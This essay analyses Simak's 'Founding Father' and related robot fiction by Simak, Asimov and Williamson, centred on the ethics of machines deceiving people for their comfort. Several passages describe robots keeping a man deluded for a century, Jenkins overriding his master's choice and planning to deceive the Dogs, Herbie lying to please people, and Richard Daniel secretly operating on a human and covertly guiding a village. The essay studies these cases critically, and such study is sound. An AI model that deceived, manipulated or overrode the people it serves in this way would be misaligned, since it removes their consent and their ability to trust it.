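# Clifford D. Simak's "Founding Father" (1957): robots, a lone colonist and his imaginary companions

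## The plot and publication of "Founding Father"

"Founding Father" is a short story by the American science fiction writer Clifford D. Simak, first published in *Galaxy Science Fiction* in May 1957. Its main character, Winston-Kirby, is an immortal man who has spent a century crossing space with robots and a cargo of human embryos to found a colony on another planet. He is the only adult human aboard. To keep him sane, a machine called the dimensino has given him several imaginary companions. After the voyage, his robots take the machine away and tell him the truth, but he cannot completely stop believing in his friends.

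Simak (1904–1988) came from Millville, Wisconsin. He worked in newspapers from 1929 to 1976, mostly at the *Minneapolis Star*, and wrote fiction alongside the job. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Simak, Clifford D*, he published more than 140 stories, beginning in 1931, and his best-known book is still *City* (1952), a set of linked tales in which people leave first the cities and then the Earth. In the 1940s he wrote mainly for the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction*. In 1950 he also began selling to *Galaxy*, a new magazine edited by H. L. Gold.

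### Publication

By 1957 *Galaxy* was publishing most of Simak's work. A reader commenting on Science Fiction Ruminations' *Book Review* of one of his collections counts 26 Simak items in *Galaxy*, against four appearances in *Astounding* during the 1950s. "Founding Father" appeared in the May 1957 issue (volume 14, number 1), which cost 35 cents. It was the second of three Simak stories in consecutive issues, after "Operation Stinky," a comedy about a skunk-like alien, in April and before "Lulu," about a spaceship that falls in love with its crew, in June. According to Author Wars' *Galaxy Science Fiction, May 1957*, the Internet Archive has a scan of the whole magazine.

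Author Wars' *Founding Father* lists three collections that reprinted the story in the following ten years. The first was *The Worlds of Clifford Simak*, which Simon & Schuster published in hardcover in 1960. According to LibraryThing's *The Worlds of Clifford Simak*, it held twelve stories, nine of them from *Galaxy*. Avon then split the book into two paperbacks of six stories each. The 1961 volume kept the original title, and the 1962 volume, *Other Worlds of Clifford Simak*, included "Founding Father". In 1967 the London firm Faber and Faber published *Best Science Fiction Stories of Clifford D. Simak*, a collection of seven stories that opens with "Founding Father".

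The modern edition is *The Complete Short Fiction of Clifford D. Simak*, a fourteen-volume set that Open Road Media began to issue in 2015. Its editor, David W. Wixon, was a friend of Simak's and became executor of his literary estate. In the comments to Black Gate's *David W. Wixon on Editing The Complete Short Fiction*, Wixon explained that the set was to include every known piece of short fiction that Simak had published professionally. He did not arrange the stories by date or theme, but tried to put a couple of really good ones in each volume.

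Two later stories with the same title, both unrelated to Winston-Kirby, also appeared in *Galaxy*. J. F. Bone's was published in April 1962 (Author Wars, *Founding Father* entry for Bone), and Isaac Asimov's in October 1965 (Inventaire, *Founding Father*).

Readers have disagreed about how good Simak's story is. In his October 2024 review on Science Fiction Ruminations, the critic Joachim Boaz gave it 4.75 out of 5 and thought it the best thing in the 1967 book. He still listed it among his favorite Simak stories in a 2026 review of the 1961 paperback on the same site. A LibraryThing reader gave it three stars, among the lowest marks in the 1960 collection.

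### The story

Boaz quotes the story repeatedly, with page numbers from the 1967 collection. Robert J. Ewald summarized it more briefly in *When the Fires Burn High and the Wind Is from the North* (2006), a book on Simak's pastoral fiction. Simak Bibliography's *Founding Father* includes Ewald's summary. The two accounts agree on the main events.

Winston-Kirby at first believes that he is one of six immortals who escaped from Earth to a peaceful planet. They live in an old-fashioned manor house, where they spend their time reading and talking near the fireplace. He is content, but he has one small doubt. He reflects that it was not often that "six persons could live intimately for a hundred years ..." or without a touch of cabin fever.

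Boaz counts Winston-Kirby as one of the six, which leaves five companions. The ship had only one human overseer from the start, so the companions are not memories of a crew that died on the way.

Then a robot tells him. Ewald writes of "his robots" doing so, while Boaz has a single unnamed robot speak. The words Boaz quotes fit both versions, because the speaker says "we" throughout. "We let you keep them as long as we could," the robot explains. "But we needed the equipment for the incubators." The colony cannot begin until the embryos have grown, so the robot's reason for ending the illusion is practical. In the lines Boaz quotes, the robot does not tell Winston-Kirby that he has recovered or that he had a right to know, and the first sentence implies that the robots would have let him keep his friends longer if they had had equipment to spare.

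Simak reveals near the beginning that the companions are unreal, and he spends much of the story on how a man responds after hearing the truth. Boaz places the doubt about the quarrels on page 11 of the collection and the robot's explanation on page 13, while the passages about Winston-Kirby's future are still going on at page 17.

At first Winston-Kirby despairs. Alone in his room, he comes "face to face" with a "sick sense of loss." Nobody has died, but by his own reckoning he had lived with these people for a century, and they were all the company he had. He understands why he needed them. To get through a hundred years in space, a man must have a delusion, and companionship, to give him "security and purpose day to day." The companionship must also be "more than human," a phrase that Boaz singles out as perhaps the most disturbing thing in the story.

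He also has to face the purpose of the voyage. In the illusion he had got away from Earth, but Earth had sent him, out of what Boaz calls a desperate desire for empire. He was suited to the task because he is a mutant who does not die. Presumably an ordinary man would not have outlived the crossing, and the children will need someone who can stay with them for a long time. He is the founding father of the title, who will be "father, proctor, judge, sage and administrator" to the children and the "glorified Old Man" of a new tribe. This position is lonelier than the one he has lost, because he lived among fellow immortals in the manor house, and in the colony everyone except the robots will be in his charge.

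Although the colonist now knows the facts, Ewald writes that he cannot totally dispel the illusion, and Boaz likewise says that pieces of the old life keep returning. In the last line he hears steps on the stairway and "the sound of many happy, friendly voices, coming up to get him."

Ewald rightly calls this ending ambiguous. The line gives only the sounds Winston-Kirby hears. It leaves open whether he believes they are real, whether he will get up and go with them, and what happens to the colony if he does. The dimensino is probably not producing the voices, since the robots have by then claimed its equipment for the incubators. They more likely come from Winston-Kirby's own mind, since he has had a hundred years to get used to them.

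### The dimensino, and what Winston-Kirby knew

Ewald describes the dimensino as a machine that people on Earth provided for the trip to preserve Winston-Kirby's sanity, and that "deluded him with imaginary companions." Boaz writes that the house and the fireside were also part of this "deliberately constructed delusion." Neither critic says how the machine produced the delusion, whether by acting on his senses or directly on his brain, or who chose a manor house.

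Under the dimensino's influence, he correctly believed that he was immortal, that he had left Earth, and that about a hundred years had passed. He also believed in five companions and a home that did not exist, and he thought the journey was an escape when it was an assignment. The mistake about the journey needs a further explanation, because a machine that only showed him people and rooms would have left him knowing why he was aboard. Either the dimensino also changed his beliefs about his own past, or he forgot his real past over the decades and the machine's version replaced it. The passages that Boaz quotes are compatible with both explanations.

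The absence of quarrels, which made him wonder, also has an explanation in the story's own terms. If companionship had to be "more than human" to last a century, the companions had to be easier to live with than people are. Real housemates would have got on his nerves, and on a ship with no one else to turn to, that might have defeated the purpose. The lack of friction made the illusion restful, but it was also the only thing in it that he found suspicious, since he evidently remembered enough about real households to find a hundred years without a quarrel unbelievable. He does not seem to have pursued the thought, because he still has to learn the truth from the robot.

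It is harder to say how much Winston-Kirby knew before he left Earth. After the robot's explanation, he knows why a delusion was necessary and what his duties will be. He may be remembering this, in which case someone presumably briefed him before departure, and he may have known to expect the dimensino. He may also have worked out part of it in his room, soon after hearing the robot's explanation. Neither Boaz nor Ewald mentions a scene in which anyone describes the machine to him in advance or asks whether he will accept it. The LibraryThing reader who gave the story three stars called it a tale about the uses and pitfalls of self-deception, which implies that Winston-Kirby helped produce his own false belief. Ewald's wording gives him no part in it, attributing the delusion to the machine that people on Earth supplied.

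## Who deceives the colonist, and whether it is justified

In the usual philosophical sense, a person deceives someone by deliberately causing them to form or keep a belief that the deceiver knows is false. Staying silent so that a mistake will last is also deception. People deceive themselves when they keep a false belief despite the evidence because they want it to be true. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, *DSM-5* (2013), defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change when the evidence conflicts with them. The definition does not specify where the belief came from.

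Simak and Boaz both use "delusion" for what the dimensino produced. By the psychiatric definition, Winston-Kirby was probably not deluded during the voyage, because he was reasoning fairly well from false evidence. Everything he saw and heard supported his belief in the companions, and he noticed oddities such as a century without a quarrel. The psychiatric term may fit him better after the robot's explanation, when he has good reason to think the companions never existed but may go on believing in them anyway.

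### Planners, robots and the colonist's own mind

The people on Earth who planned the voyage are responsible for designing the illusion. They meant it to keep Winston-Kirby sane, so it is a comforting deception, which causes or maintains a false belief in someone because the belief spares them distress. The planners were also the people least able to correct a mistake, because once the ship had gone they could not easily judge how the illusion was affecting him. Unless they were immortal too, they had died before he learned the truth, so he can complain only to the robots.

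The robots kept the illusion going and then ended it. When one of them says that they "let" him keep his friends, the word implies that they could have taken the friends away sooner. They were therefore deceiving him throughout the voyage, even if none of them ever lied to him. How much blame they deserve depends on how free they were. If they were only following instructions, the planners are responsible. In a comment below his review, however, Boaz observes that Simak seldom treats his robots as "programmed," so that they seem "entirely sentient and thus not constrained at all" by the people who built them. If that is true of these robots, they share responsibility for keeping silent for a century. They also deserve some credit for telling him the truth, since they could have said that his friends had died or moved away and he could not have checked.

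Afterward, no one else is deceiving him, yet he still hears the voices. If he knows that nobody is there, he is hallucinating but has no false belief. If he lets himself believe in the voices because the house is lonely, he is deceiving himself. If he understands the robot's explanation but cannot help believing that his friends are on the stairs, he has a delusion in the psychiatric sense. Ewald writes that the colonist "cannot totally dispel the illusion", which suggests that he is unable to stop and counts against self-deception, but the story's last line fits all three possibilities.

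The book-listing site Margins describes the story differently. Its unsigned entry for the 1962 paperback *Other Worlds of Clifford Simak* sums it up as "Self-delusion is a helpful drug —- in small doses!" The entry gives no source for the line, which may come from the paperback's publisher. The line fits the ending better than the voyage, during which other people's machinery kept Winston-Kirby deluded for a hundred years. At most, he contributed by failing to follow up his doubt about the quarrels, and it is hard to see how he could have investigated it from inside the illusion.

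### If he agreed to it, and if he did not

Prior consent means agreeing in advance to be deceived. It is uncertain whether Winston-Kirby gave it, so both cases need considering.

If the colonist agreed to be deceived, the planners did not wrong him simply by misleading him. He was roughly like a volunteer in a drug trial who agrees not to be told whether his pills are real. He would even have arranged his own false belief, using the planners and the dimensino to do it, and the LibraryThing reader who called this a story of self-deception would be largely right.

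His consent would still have had limits. A man might agree to imaginary friends without agreeing to forget why he was on the ship, and Winston-Kirby came to believe that he had escaped from Earth when in fact Earth had sent him. Unlike a volunteer in a drug trial, he could not withdraw, because he did not know there was anything to withdraw from. The robots would have had to decide for him when to stop. No one could have told him beforehand what it would be like to lose five friends after a century, unless someone else had already been through it.

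If he did not consent, the planners made a decision about his mind that he was entitled to make himself. They could have asked Winston-Kirby while he was awake on Earth before the ship left, which weakens the defence that he would have agreed. Doctors use that reasoning when they operate on an unconscious patient, but they use it because the patient cannot answer. Asking him would probably not have spoiled the illusion either. By the end of the voyage he had forgotten that he was on a mission, so he could presumably have forgotten a conversation about the dimensino as well.

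Winston-Kirby concludes, alone in his room, that a delusion was necessary, but this is weak evidence of consent. He may understand why the planners deceived him and still think they should have asked. He is also in a poor position to object, since he is on a new planet with only robots to help him.

Whether he agreed to the voyage also matters. If he did not, the false belief that he had escaped from Earth looks worse, because it would have left him no reason to resist or turn the ship around.

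### The case for deceiving him

Without relying on consent, someone could defend the planners and the robots with the following argument:

1. A lone human mind would not survive a century in space.
2. Companionship protects such a mind only if the person believes that the companions are real.
3. Winston-Kirby's survival is good for him, and not only for the colony.
4. No honest method would have protected him.
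5. The robots can end the illusion without doing him worse harm than it prevented.

If all of this is true, the deception saved him from something terrible when nothing else would have worked, and he could bear the harm it did him. Many people who think lying is usually wrong would accept it in that case.

Simak more or less stipulates that a lone mind would break down, and Winston-Kirby accepts this. According to Boaz, the story's premise is that space travel damages people psychologically unless technology helps them, and that the help can cause its own trauma. Boaz finds the same premise in Simak's later "Conditions of Employment". We can reasonably grant the point, but it justifies the illusion only during the crossing. The robots kept the companions going until they needed the equipment for the incubators. If any time passed between the landing and that moment, the danger that justified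 the illusion was already over, and the robots were prolonging the illusion for some other reason, probably kindness.

It is less clear that he had to believe in the companions. The lack of quarrels made him wonder, but he stayed content. His belief may have been strong enough to survive the doubt, or he may not have needed to be fully convinced. People get comfort from characters in novels, and reading was one of his main occupations in the manor house. But according to the story, the companionship had to give him "security," and it would be hard to feel secure with friends he knew the robots could switch off.

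The colonist's belief in his companions was probably only one of the things that protected him, and perhaps not the most important. If everything had depended on it, the planners should have included a few quarrels to make the companions more convincing. Instead they gave him what Boaz calls "a manufactured peace, a utopian dream."

Even if the colonist needed to believe in his friends to stay sane, that would not justify the story that they had all escaped from Earth. He could have had five convincing companions and still known that they were on their way to found a colony. The story may have made him calmer by letting him rest instead of dreading his assignment for a century, but that is a much weaker reason than saving his sanity.

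### Whose good the illusion served

Given that he was on the ship, Winston-Kirby was clearly better off sane than mad, especially because he was immortal and a breakdown might have spoiled thousands of years of his life rather than a few decades. But he was in danger only because Earth had put him there. An employer who sends a diver into deep water helps him by supplying an air hose, but it does not follow that sending him down was good for him.

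Boaz mainly sees Winston-Kirby as a worker damaged by humanity's drive "to act, exploit, and expand." He reviewed the story for a series on science fiction that is critical of space agencies, astronauts and the culture that produced them, and he calls such workers "the discarded chaff of humanity's omnipresent desire to expand no matter the cost." On this view, the dimensino is industrial equipment that keeps the worker usable until he reaches the site, where it is taken back for parts.

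The robot's explanation supports Boaz, since nothing in the words he quotes suggests that Winston-Kirby had any say. But "discarded" is not quite the right word, because Earth has given him a job as father and judge to a whole people. He does not die, so the job may never end. He could come to value it, as people do find meaning in duties they did not choose, but the story stops too early to show whether he does. His own good and the colony's coincide during the voyage but conflict when the robots need the equipment, and the robots then put the colony first.

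### Whether honesty could have worked

The claim that no honest method would have protected him is the least supported part of the argument. The most obvious alternative is that the robots already on board might have kept him company openly. They can talk, and they care enough about him to let him keep his friends as long as possible. The planners evidently thought such company would not be enough, and they may have been right, since the robots also waited on him and he might never have regarded them as equals.

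He could also have used the dimensino knowingly, as people use novels, or the robots could have switched it off at intervals and reminded him where he was. Another immortal might have come with him, if Earth had one to spare. Growing some of the children during the voyage would have given him real company, but he would have seen them grow old and die. The robots also needed the dimensino's equipment for the incubators, so he could not have had both the children and the dimensino at once on this ship. Each alternative has drawbacks, but neither Boaz nor Ewald mentions anyone in the story considering them, and deception can be defended as a last resort only if someone has tried or at least examined the other options.

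### Ending the illusion

The strongest objection to how the robots treat Winston-Kirby is that they tell him the truth when they need the equipment for the incubators, rather than when he is ready to hear it. If the deception was for his benefit, his condition should have determined when it stopped.

The dimensino might have made the change easier. Over the last few years of the voyage, his friends could have moved out one at a time, begun to talk about the mission, or told him what they were. The robots were generous in letting him keep his friends as long as possible, but he might have been better off with fewer days and more preparation. The planners may share the blame. If they designed the dimensino and the incubators to use the same equipment, they knew before the ship left that he would lose his friends just as the colony's work began.

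How much harm this did depends on the ending, which Ewald treats as ambiguous. One can read it as fairly hopeful, because hearing absent people does not by itself mean that someone has lost his mind. In *The Hallucinations of Widowhood* (1971), the Welsh doctor W. Dewi Rees reported on interviews with 293 widowed people. Nearly half had sensed a dead spouse's presence in some way, about 13 percent had heard the spouse, and most who had such experiences found them helpful. Winston-Kirby's friends were imaginary, but he is grieving for them much as a widower would, and the voices may be a stage of grief that will pass.

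On a darker reading, the colonist is about to return to the imaginary manor house and stay there. That would also harm the children, who will depend on him as their only human parent and have not agreed to anything. If a hundred years of the dimensino have left him unable to tell real people from imaginary ones, the planners kept him sane during the voyage only for him to lose his sanity when the colony needed it. Boaz's observation that pieces of the old life "keep on creeping in" makes this a serious possibility. The robots cannot claim to have ended the illusion safely, because it has not clearly ended by the close of the story.

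### Nozick's experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked by stimulating their brains while they floated in a tank. Users might feel that they were writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. They would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, spend those years in the tank without knowing they were there, and come out briefly to choose the next two. Nozick thought that we would refuse to plug in, because we want to do things and not merely feel as if we had done them, to be a certain sort of person, and to live in a world deeper than one that people have built for us.

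The user of Nozick's experience machine chooses to enter it, chooses what it will show him, and can reconsider every two years. If Winston-Kirby consented beforehand, he resembles this user for the first two years but never gets the chance to reconsider. If he did not, he resembles someone whom others have put in the tank. Nozick's reasons for refusing the machine also have less force on a spaceship, because Winston-Kirby would have been giving up a century of solitude that he probably could not survive, rather than an ordinary life with real friends. The comparison still reveals a loss unrelated to pain, since for a hundred years he believed he was a good friend to five people who did not exist.

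Nozick set aside duties to other people by supposing that they could all plug in too, and he told readers to ignore who would service the machines. In Simak's story, the robots service the machine, and it has to stop because of the embryos.

Winston-Kirby's position is closer to the one the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could choose to leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, a little under half chose to stay. When he told them that they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87 percent did. Many people would apparently accept an illusion they already lived in, particularly if the reality was grim. Winston-Kirby also learns that he has been living in an illusion, but the robots have already taken the machine, so he does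 not get to choose.

### Deception by care robots

Philosophers have debated a similar problem in the care of old people. In an early objection, *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued that robots cannot meet older people's social and emotional needs, that using them would probably reduce human contact, and that trying to replace real social interaction with imitations is unethical. The concern about human contact does not apply to Winston-Kirby during the voyage, because there was no one on the ship for the companions to replace, but the objection to imitation does, since he wanted friends and got only the belief that he had them. Andreas Matthias defended some deception in *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015). He examined how it affects patients' trust and autonomy, proposed four conditions under which it would be permissible, and argued that in some cases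 it could even be the right thing to do.

In *Human Perceptions of Social Robot Deception Behaviors* (2024), Andres Rosero and colleagues asked 498 people to each judge one of three scenarios in which a robot deceives someone. In one, a robot caring for a woman with Alzheimer's disease tells her that her late husband will be home soon. In another, a cleaning robot secretly films a house, and in the third, a robot working in a shop pretends to feel pain. Participants disapproved most of the secret filming and least of the lie to the patient, which many defended as sparing her unnecessary distress. They tended to blame developers or owners for the deceptions they found unacceptable.

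The robots' treatment of Winston-Kirby resembles the lie about the husband in that both spare a lonely person distress. But the woman with Alzheimer's may soon forget the truth and suffer the same bereavement each time someone tells her. Winston-Kirby can understand the truth, remember it and act on it, and he will need it to bring up the children.

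## How the story compares with Simak's other helpful robots

Simak wrote about robots throughout his career, and most of them are benevolent, meaning they try to do what they think is good for people. A benevolent robot can still do harm, because it may misjudge what someone wants or have other people to look after. In "Founding Father" the robots let Winston-Kirby keep his friends for as long as possible, which he would probably have wanted, and then put the embryos first.

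A typical Simak robot is an old family servant who has lived in the same house for generations and knows its history better than anyone alive. Simak once said that he made the dogs and robots in *City* the kind of people he would like to live with, because real people were not like that. The planners of Winston-Kirby's voyage had much the same idea when they gave him companions who never quarreled.

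Simak also wrote about robots with no such character. In "'You'll Never Go Home Again!'" (1951), later retitled "Beachhead," a survey party lands on an unexplored planet. Its robots burn everything around the ship with flamethrowers and use radiation to kill whatever lives in the soil, while the human officers drink highballs on board. In Science Fiction Ruminations' *Short Story Reviews* (2024), Joachim Boaz describes the operation as ruthlessly efficient and does not mention the robots having feelings. The officers decided what the robots would do and are to blame for it.

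### Jenkins

Simak's best-known robot is Jenkins, butler to the Webster family in *City*. "Huddling Place" (1944) is set in 2117, when the Websters have lived on their country estate for two hundred years. Robots bring them whatever they need, so they never go anywhere, and Jerome Webster has become terrified of leaving home. He is an expert on the Martian brain, and his old friend Juwain, a Martian philosopher, will die unless Webster comes to Mars. Juwain has developed an idea that could advance humanity by ten thousand years in two generations. After a struggle with himself, Webster decides to go, but, as Ewald recounts, Jenkins has already sent the ship away.

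Jenkins tells the crew that his master could not possibly want to go to Mars, which for years would have been true. He means well and is doing what he thinks Webster wants, but he could have avoided the mistake by asking. Juwain dies, and the loss of his philosophy affects several of the later stories.

Webster and Winston-Kirby each live comfortably in a country house while people elsewhere need them. Jenkins keeps Webster at home just when Webster has found the courage to leave. Winston-Kirby's robots end his stay in the manor house before he has shown any wish to go. They hurt him more than Jenkins hurts Webster, at least at first, but they leave him able to do his work. No robot in either story asks the man what he wants before acting.

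Later in *City*, most of humanity leaves Earth for a new life on Jupiter, and Jenkins stays behind to watch over a race of intelligent Dogs. He no longer puts people first. In "Aesop" (1947), the Dogs have persuaded the other animals to stop killing, and the few humans still at large live peacefully among them. Then a young man makes a bow and arrow and kills a robin. Jenkins concludes that people will always go back to killing, and he takes the humans away to another world so that the Dogs can have Earth.

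In "The Trouble with Ants" (1951), ants are covering the Earth with an enormous building, and the Dogs do not know how to stop them. Jenkins goes to Geneva, where some humans lie in suspended animation, and wakes one of the Websters to ask for advice. Webster suggests poison. Jenkins decides that losing a world is better than going back to killing. He means to let Homer, the Dog waiting for his answer, believe that the humans had no way of dealing with ants.

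Jenkins deceives the Dogs for what he sees as their own good, though he expects Homer to be terribly disappointed. He wants to protect their innocence, but they may lose their planet without knowing that they had a choice. He also seems to have kept much else from them. Black Gate's *A World Gone to the Dogs* quotes the preface to *City*, in which pups at the fireside ask "What is Man?" and "What is a war?" Jenkins could have told their ancestors, because he had served human beings for centuries. Winston-Kirby's robots also put a younger generation ahead of the person in their care, but they told him what they were doing.

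### Richard Daniel

"All the Traps of Earth" (Simak, 1960) reverses the situation in "Founding Father," because people propose to alter a robot's mind and tell him that he will be better off. Richard Daniel has served the Barrington family for six hundred years when the last of them dies in debt. His final job is to list the contents of the house for auction, and he ends the list with himself: "One domestic robot, Richard Daniel, antiquated but in good repair." The law forbids robots to keep the same memories for more than a hundred years, so the authorities will erase his before they sell him. He attributes the law to human vanity, since people live for about a century and do not like to think of their servants outliving them by thousands of years.

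Richard Daniel consults a lawyer, who is sympathetic but cannot see why he minds so much. The lawyer says that he will have a better body and more intelligence, that memories of a dead family may become painful, and that afterward he will have nothing to regret. Richard Daniel replies that his memories are a comfort and that he could not face being anybody else.

A defender of the dimensino could use the lawyer's argument, since both assume that changing what someone believes about his past is acceptable if it makes him feel better. Richard Daniel at least hears the proposal in advance and can run away. He also has a stronger reason than Winston-Kirby to hold on to his past, because the Barringtons were real.

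Richard Daniel escapes by clinging to the outside of a starship. Traveling through hyperspace without protection gives him the power to see machines, and later people, as diagrams and to repair them by thought. He is still homesick, and in a rented cubicle on a planet of robots he hears the Barringtons' house "calling all across the light years of space" for him to come back. The scene closely resembles the end of "Founding Father," in which Winston-Kirby hears his friends on the stairs. Richard Daniel is shaken, but he goes for a walk to steady himself and continues his escape. This slightly favors the hopeful reading of Winston-Kirby's last scene, because a Simak character can evidently hear a lost home calling and still get on with his life.

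Richard Daniel is not benevolent to everyone. He picks up a steel bar to kill an old robot who might connect him with an explosion at the spaceport, and stops only because he discovers that he can disable the robot by thought. Soon afterward he accepts a new body that was meant for his victim.

Richard Daniel behaves better on a shabby freighter that takes him on as an unpaid hand. When the cook gets appendicitis and the ship's drunken doctor is too shaky to operate, Richard Daniel cures the cook while hidden from him in the cargo hold, and tells no one. Afterward he is appalled that he, a robot, dared to interfere with a human body. The cook wanted to get well, but he never learns who treated him or how.

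At the end, Richard Daniel leaves the freighter at Sleepy Hollow, a farming village on the planet Arcadia that sees a ship about once in three years. A baby is sick and the radio is broken. A villager tells him to make himself at home, and he decides to stay. He will be useful in ways the villagers want. But he also sees "a culture to be planned and guided," and he hopes to pass on his powers to the villagers' descendants over the generations, a plan the man who welcomed him knows nothing about.

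In this last scene Richard Daniel is in much the same position as Winston-Kirby. Both are practically immortal and will guide a small settlement long after its first inhabitants are dead. But the robot chose the work and is happy about it. He even admits that he needs the villagers to need him. Winston-Kirby learns of his duties while he is grieving, and it is uncertain whether he ever agreed to them.

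### The objection about servitude

Boaz gives "All the Traps of Earth" 4 out of 5, but Simak's contented robot servants make him uneasy. He writes that they can feel like "revisionist takes on historical human servitude," and that they clash with Simak's dislike of capitalism and his sympathy for people and aliens of every kind. In a comment below the review, he adds that Richard Daniel never looks back on his six hundred years of service as cruel. The SF Encyclopedia similarly calls Jenkins's early behavior "uncomfortably Stepin-Fetchit-like." Stepin Fetchit was a Black American film actor who became famous in the 1930s for playing lazy, servile characters.

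Much in "All the Traps of Earth" supports Boaz. Richard Daniel is legally property. The Barringtons treated him kindly for six centuries but apparently never arranged for his freedom, so their creditors can now sell him along with the china. When he runs away, he breaks the law by going out at night without a master's permission, and dogs soon chase him through back gardens as if he were a fugitive slave. Over the family's mantel hangs a sword that a Barrington carried in the "War Between the States," a name many Southerners preferred for the American Civil War. Yet Richard Daniel does not hold his lack of freedom against the family. He is proud of them and treasures the signs of their regard, which include a second name and a cubbyhole behind the kitchen.

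Simak does recognize the injustice, however. Richard Daniel sees through the law that would erase him, and he comes to despise the freighter's captain, who asks who owns him, gets no answer, and drops the matter so that he can keep a robot for nothing. When Richard Daniel leaves the ship, he declares, "I am my own robot." Simak also makes the robot's return to service uneasy. After congratulating himself on escaping all the traps of Earth, Richard Daniel realizes that the greatest trap was inside him, evidently his need to serve, but he still walks into the village contentedly.

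How troubling this is depends on where the need came from. If Simak's robots are as free as Boaz thinks, Richard Daniel's wish to help is his own, and he is no more trapped than a devoted nurse. But Richard Daniel thinks of service as "the purpose in him" and wonders whether helping humanity was the prime purpose of all robots. If his makers built him to enjoy serving, his contentment is poor evidence that the Barringtons treated him fairly. So a narrower form of the objection still holds. Simak condemns the law that makes Richard Daniel property, but he is too fond of the Barringtons to ask much of them as owners.

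"Founding Father" is less open to this complaint. Its robots look after Winston-Kirby, but they also decide what he learns and when, and he depends on them far more than a master usually depends on servants. It is still uncomfortable that they will apparently do much of the work of building a colony for humans, and the parts of the story that Boaz and Ewald describe do not mention what the robots want for themselves.

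### Company and homesickness in space

"Lulu," which *Galaxy* printed the month after "Founding Father," is a comedy about a similar problem. Lulu is a Planet Exploration Robot, a spaceship, laboratory and base in one. Her designers gave her a female personality to keep her three crewmen company on a long voyage. Jimmy, one of the crew, writes bad romantic poetry, and Lulu's memory contains sentimental novels. She falls in love with all three men and elopes with them.

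The men try to put Lulu off by sitting around and never tidying up. According to Ewald, she retaliates by landing on a planet, tricking them into going outside, and taking up with Elmer, a part-living, part-machine creature like a rhinoceros on wheels. Elmer wants the phosphate in the men's bones. When they complain, Lulu tells them that if he contained a metal they wanted, they would "break him up without a second thought." Jimmy wins her back with a poem, and his crewmates advise him to write about the comforts of home in future. According to Tangent Online's *X Minus One*, the radio series of that name broadcast a version of the story on October 31, 1957.

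The crew know that Lulu is a ship, which shows that Simak could imagine artificial company that did not depend on a false belief. "Lulu" does not prove that honesty would have worked for Winston-Kirby, since Lulu's crewmen also have one another and he had a century to get through. But it suggests why planners might prefer an illusion. Lulu has real wishes, which make her hard to live with, whereas the dimensino's companions had none that could get in Winston-Kirby's way. Boaz thinks "Lulu" the worst story in the 1967 collection and notes that Simak barely explores the idea of designing a character to keep a crew sane.

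Simak returned to the subject more seriously in "Condition of Employment" (*Galaxy*, April 1960), whose title Boaz gives in the plural. In Boaz's account, a spaceship engineer named Anson Cooper wakes in a drab room on Earth, lonely and desperate to get back to Mars, where he plans to live on the family ranch and marry a woman named Ellen. He is running out of money, and his record has several blemishes, perhaps because he has broken down in space before. A captain who needs a crew for an emergency flight to Mars hires him, although the union's agent refuses to vouch for him.

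The voyage is terrible. Ordinary passengers can take tranquilizers, but the crew must stay alert, because a small mistake could kill everyone. On Mars, Cooper tells a doctor that he could never have made it if he had not "been psychoed," which seems to mean psychological conditioning. Then his homesickness returns, this time for Earth. Margins' *Condition of Employment* explains briefly that only homesickness will make spacemen risk their lives, so someone induces it. Ellen and the ranch may be inventions too, although Boaz does not say so.

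Boaz pairs this story with "Founding Father," but the dimensino made Winston-Kirby content to stay where he was, while Cooper's conditioning makes him miserable so that he will leave. The conditioning can't be defended as a comforting deception, since it causes the distress that drives him back to work.

Cooper's gratitude to the doctor also shows how limited consent can be. He knows he has had psychological treatment and is glad of the part that got him through the flight, but he does not seem to know that his longing for Mars was also part of it. Any consent Winston-Kirby gave may have been just as partial. Boaz's account of Cooper's story mentions no robots. Whoever arranged the conditioning has an interest in keeping ships crewed, and nobody has a practical reason to tell Cooper the truth as long as he can fly. Winston-Kirby's robots had a practical reason to tell him the truth, because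 he could not bring up the children while living in an imaginary house.

### Asimov's and Williamson's robots

In two well-known stories by other writers, robots take kindness much further. In Isaac Asimov's "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot named Herbie must not injure people, and he counts hurt feelings as an injury, so he tells everyone what they want to hear. He assures the robot psychologist Susan Calvin that the man she loves also loves her. When she learns that the man is engaged to someone else, she makes Herbie see that he will hurt people whether he lies or tells the truth, and his mind breaks down. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots obey an instruction to serve people and guard them from harm. They forbid anything risky, including most of what people enjoy, and operate on the brains of those who stay unhappy. Winston-Kirby's robots are more sensible than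 Herbie or Williamson's robots. They can hurt him with the truth without breaking down, and they give him a difficult job instead of protecting him from it.

### Whom the story warns against

Simak seems to have left no comment on "Founding Father," but he did discuss technology in general. In a 1975 interview with the fanzine *Luna Monthly*, which Boaz quotes, he complained that people used it "to advance the cause of our commercial-industrial society" when it should have served "the betterment of mankind." Sharp (2023), in *A Pastoral Philosophy of Clifford D. Simak*, reports that Simak told another interviewer he could not bear a future dominated by humans. Both remarks suggest he worried more about people than about machines.

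"Founding Father" fits that pattern. The dimensino does not go wrong, and the robots do not rebel. People on Earth decided to send Winston-Kirby and to keep him sane with a delusion. Simak's earlier robot Jenkins would serve better as a warning about robots, because his affection for his master does damage when he acts without asking. The robots on Winston-Kirby's ship may have waited too long to tell him the truth, but they did tell him, whereas Jenkins does not intend to tell the Dogs.

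The story is therefore mainly a warning about the people who use machines, but it is milder than "Condition of Employment." Cooper's conditioning wears him out for the sake of the next flight. The planners in "Founding Father" wanted a colony, but they also took some trouble to make a century pleasant for a lonely man. They were wrong to treat his peace of mind as a technical problem that they could solve for the voyage and then leave to the robots.
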